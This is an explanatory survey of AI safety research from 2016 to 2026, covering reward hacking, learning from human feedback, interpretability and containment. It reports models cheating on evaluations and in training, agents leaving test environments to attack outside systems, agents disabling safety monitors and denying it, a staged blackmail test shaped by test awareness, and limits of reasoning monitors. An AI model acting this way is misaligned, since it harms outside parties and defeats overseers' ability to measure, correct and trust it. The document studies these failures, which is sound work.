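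Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out some topics. They supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economic effects, but limited their paper to accidents. Their list therefore didn't cover people who use AI to do harm, although Steinhardt had named cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among the largest dangers in his essay. Amodei and colleagues mention corrigibility only briefly, in their discussion of side effects, where they call the shutdown problem interesting in its own right.

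The absence of interpretability from the five problems is more surprising. Steinhardt's essay and the list he and Amodei gave GiveWell had both included it, and Olah had spent years making pictures of what networks compute. Without interpretability, people can judge a system only by its behaviour, and they would not catch one that hides a mistake in its objective.

Steinhardt and John Schulman, who had both worked on the 2016 list, helped to revise it in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring (identifying hazards in a system), alignment, and external safety (reducing hazards that arise when people use the system). The monitoring and external safety categories gave a clearer place to problems that the 2016 list, with its example of a cleaning robot, had covered only marginally.

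## 2016 to 2026: the chosen safety problems in experiments and deployed systems

The problems that researchers listed in 2015 and 2016 mostly concerned machines that did not yet exist. By 2026, several had appeared in commercial language models. Reward hacking was common enough to make measurements of models' abilities unreliable, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computer systems during tests. Learning from human judgements, which began with simulated robots and Atari games, had become a standard part of building chatbots. Interpretability research had moved from pictures of what activates a single unit to experiments that change a model's answer by editing one concept inside it.

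### Reward hacking

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a player earns points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI trained a reinforcement learning agent on this score, assuming that it reflected the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

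The targets are an example of reward shaping, which gives extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Google DeepMind (2020) used the boat to explain how such rewards can change which strategy is best. In a made-up example, finishing earns 500 points and each circle earns 30, so an agent with time for 17 circles scores more by never finishing. Shaping avoids this if it is "potential-based", meaning that every position has a fixed value and the agent earns only the change in value. A boat that moves from 20% to 30% of the way round might earn 10 points, but it would lose them by going back, so circling back to the same place would earn nothing. This works for a race because the designer knows what counts as progress, but it helps much less with a task such as writing good software.

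Clark and Amodei suggested imitating human players, asking people to rate the agent's behaviour, or training on many games so that the agent could infer a "common sense" reward for a new one. They warned that the last approach could also fail, because an agent might learn from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty and then apply that lesson where the consequences were more serious.

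Ten years later, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden method, for instance by extracting the expected answer. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

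| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester excludes the four tasks with cheating, the rate is 50%, based on only six tasks. In METR's case, excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

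METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Based on other evidence, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR said this had not changed its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

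Cheating during training may matter more than cheating on a test, because training can reinforce it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on a new model in February. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

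To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model attacked systems outside its task and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved as much. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead a model to do other harmful things. It does not show how much a few faulty tasks among many sound ones would matter, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training caused all the misbehaviour it has seen.

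In 2016, Amodei and colleagues expected more capable agents to find more ways to hack a reward. Later evidence supports this, although METR cautions that a task's wording also affects how often a model cheats.

### Learning from human judgements

The agent in the boat race pursued the wrong objective because somebody had to write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the written objective with a network that learns what people want. The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

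1. An agent acts in a game or simulation and tries to maximise the reward that a second network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and R(B) the same sum for clip B. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers A is

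P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the softmax function again, applied to two options. Suppose R(A) = 2 and R(B) = 1. The exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the model gives a 73% chance that the person chooses A and a 27% chance that they choose B. The loss is −log P for the clip the person chose, which is 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B.

In the second case, gradient descent lowers A's reward and raises B's. If it could adjust the two sums directly, with a learning rate of 1, they would become 1.27 and 1.73, and the predicted chance that B wins would rise from 27% to 61%. It actually adjusts the reward model's weights, so the judgment also affects the rewards predicted for clips that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance that A wins from 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5%, or 71%. This keeps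 one careless choice between very different clips from having a huge effect.

The numbers of judgements were small by the standards of reinforcement learning:

| Task | Human judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Large improvement on most games, but the agent never beat the first level of Qbert |
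| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

Nobody had a formula for rewarding a backflip, but a person can recognise a good one without being able to define it. Giving the judgements for the backflip took less than an hour. For the standard tasks, hired workers answered each question in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari judgements would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

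An agent can hack a learned reward, not only a hand-written one. When the researchers collected all the judgements at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal in Pong. The agent then avoided losing points but did not try to score, and it sometimes kept the same rally going indefinitely. Collecting judgements throughout training reduced the problem because people could mark down new tricks as they appeared, though this works only when people recognise the tricks.

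OpenAI later applied the method to text, with people ranking whole answers instead of video clips. Early in 2022, the company used these rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Human judges preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, followed that November. The method, which came out of safety research, made language models useful to the public and probably sped up their development.

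People's approval is a better objective than a game score, but it is still a proxy for what they want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started to flatter users. The company thought a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. People may sincerely prefer a flattering answer when they read it and regret it later, and collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

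By 2026 the harder problem was the amount of material to check. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and watch them. Anthropic found that its engineers were writing new training tasks faster than people could check the ones its software flagged. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. People cannot look at every training task for a language model, much as the cleaning robot in the 2016 example could not ask them about every object.

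The obvious response is to have AI do more of the supervising. In August 2026 Anthropic reported encouraging results from having Claude devise its own methods for reducing alignment failures. It added that the failures in the experiment were narrower than those in real products, that it might have missed damage to abilities it did not measure, and that it had not tested whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. Reward hacking appears under that kind of training, so until someone runs that test, the result is little evidence of how well the improvements would hold up there.

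### Reading a network's intermediate results

In early interpretability work, researchers such as Chris Olah made pictures to show what individual units in a network respond to. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted an image's pixels until one unit responded as strongly as possible, which is the same calculation used in an adversarial attack. The resulting picture might show that the unit responds to dogs' faces, but it does not show what the rest of the network does with that response.

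In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that gives words in place of pictures and lets researchers test what the words do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, h, for each position in a text, and every layer updates it. The model computes the scores for the next word from the final list. The lens estimates how a small change to h in an earlier layer would affect the final lists at that position and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 sample texts:

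J = average of (d h_final / d h)

word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final list into word scores, and norm is a rescaling step. For example, take the list (3, 1), a vocabulary of two words, "spider" and "ant", and no rescaling. Suppose that raising the first number by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 2 on average, and raising the second by 1 raises the score for "ant" by 1. The scores are then 6 and 1, and softmax gives "spider" a probability of 99%. Averaging matters because it shows what the numbers generally make the model likely to write, not just what they lead to in one sentence.

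For example, in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. This is much stronger evidence than the lens reading alone, because replacing a pattern that merely accompanied the calculation would not have changed the answer. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

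These patterns make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. A model can therefore do much that the lens doesn't show.

The most important finding for safety came from a staged test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never threatened blackmail. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes did make the threat. Suppressing patterns might also disturb the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't prove that it behaved well only because it recognised the test. The experiment does give a concrete example of MIRI's 2016 worry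 that behaviour during a test may be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. It also supports Percy Liang's side of the 2015 argument with LeCun, since no improvement in accuracy would have revealed this.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it an imperfect tool that captures only part of the underlying structure. Researchers therefore have reason to investigate when a suspicious word appears, but they can't conclude much when none does. Outsiders can check some of the work because Anthropic released code for models with public weights, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them.

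### Staying within permitted limits

At the 2015 NIPS symposium, Shane Legg asked for research on how to stop a system while it is running and how to contain it. In 2017, DeepMind turned several such problems into small grid games, in which an agent could do no harm outside the grid. One game tested whether an agent would disable its own off switch. DeepMind tried two standard learning programs on the games, and neither performed satisfactorily on all of them.

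In 2026 agents caused harm outside their tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported in July that a model built to work alone for very long periods had got around restrictions during internal use. Earlier models had usually stopped at an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It found that one cause was its models' poorer memory of their instructions over long tasks. The older tests had covered shorter work, so the problem was partly distributional shift.

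The same month, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor for another research group investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. In October, two more OpenAI agents switched off or weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work, and one then denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI could not yet say whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

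Brad Knox of the University of Texas and two co-authors looked at how the July test awarded points. Financiarul reports that an agent that could not answer received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the testers caught it cheating. If a correct answer earns 1 point and either failure earns 0, a cheating attempt with a 5% chance of success is worth 0.05 points on average, compared with 0 for admitting failure. If the agent lost 1 point for being caught, the same attempt would be worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 points. Knox thought the missing penalty was probably one of the reasons for what happened.

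In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later disclosed a fourth. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this mistake, because the models had regularly described the systems as simulated. It withdrew that account in a longer assessment, and now thinks the models were willing to risk harm to finish their task and disregarded evidence that the systems were real.

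One model stopped as soon as it concluded that its surroundings were real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran it from the same point. Another, Claude Mythos 5, continued even when researchers edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was beyond doubt. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation.

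Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. The office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

These events give Bostrom's argument some support, since a model that attacks a stranger's computer to complete an exercise does harm in pursuit of a harmless goal. They are weaker evidence for his prediction that AI systems would protect themselves and gather resources over the long term. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempts to hide evidence. The incidents at OpenAI included cooperation and a false denial, but they are not clear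 evidence of lasting goals either.

### Reasoning in ordinary words

In 2015, Jacob Steinhardt asked for AI whose reasoning people could follow. Neither he nor MIRI foresaw that leading systems would write out their reasoning in English before acting. A person or another model can read this text, which researchers call the chain of thought, and look for bad intentions without special tools.

METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training models on the content of their reasoning, since penalising bad thoughts could teach a model to hide them. But if a later model misbehaves less, it may be safer or it may have learned to avoid detection, and METR said that an ordinary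 evaluation before release could not distinguish between the two.

The policy is also hard to carry out. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained some of its models on their own reasoning because of misconfigured software. What a model writes may also mislead readers even if nobody trained the model to mislead. Anthropic admitted that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about its models' beliefs from what they wrote. Some of its new monitors, which read the reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

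### Do language models make values easy to specify?

In 2015 researchers usually assumed that designers would have to define a machine's goal, or that the machine would have to infer one from people's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues still described the difficulty of writing a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg as a source of concern about AI. Training on text changed this, because books and web pages contain a great deal of information about what people value. If a language model can say that the owner of an office would mind losing a vase, nobody has to give it a list of the breakable objects there.

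In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that this counted against the older argument. If GPT-4 could judge outcomes roughly as a thoughtful person would, then a machine could already state the function that people had called hard to specify. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. The older texts partly support this reply, since Bostrom's argument never required a machine that misunderstood people. But Bostrom had also claimed that a machine that values the digits of pi would be far easier to build than one that values human welfare. Models now acquire knowledge of human welfare from their training data, so at least one part of the second task is easier than it looked.

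There is some evidence that such knowledge can guide behaviour. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning picked up information about the preferences of people around them without being trained to do so, and that extracting this information reduced the data needed to predict those preferences. The agents worked in simple environments, so this is only weak evidence. In a more direct test, from the Jacobian lens research, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the corresponding internal patterns.

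Other results support MIRI's reply. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, yet found reasons to engage in it during a simulated business test. The model that earned its honesty reward with disclaimers had presumably also learned the ordinary meaning of honesty.

The two sides may disagree more about what happens when developers use models' knowledge as a training target than about what models know. A language model can serve as the judge that rewards another system's behaviour. The trained system will then look for actions that the judge rates highly, including some that the judge may rate highly by mistake, just as the robot's search found the one plan with a wrong score. If such mistakes are rare and hard to find, Barnett's argument is strong. If more training reliably finds them, values remain hard to specify as a training target, even though a model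 can describe them well. Experience with reward hacking is a reason for caution, but newer Claude models misbehave less than Mythos 5 did, so more training does not always make behaviour worse.

### Competition between developers concerned about safety

Christiano had warned in 2015 that developers who gave up performance for safety would fall behind. Some of the fastest competitors were founded partly out of concern about safety, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees started in 2021. The two companies now compete to build the most capable models.

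On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. METR was then partway through an 11-week study of Anthropic's pace. METR found that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research, with people still in control.

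Amodei's position is not necessarily hypocritical, because a company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic also distinguishes putting safety ahead of speed inside one company, which it says it has done, from slowing the whole field, which requires coordination and a way for outsiders to verify the slowdown. But every competitor can use the same reasoning to justify going fast until there is an agreement to slow down.

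Competition also limits what outsiders can verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He defended the decision, arguing that a guide to faster progress would increase the risks METR was worried about, but accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check.
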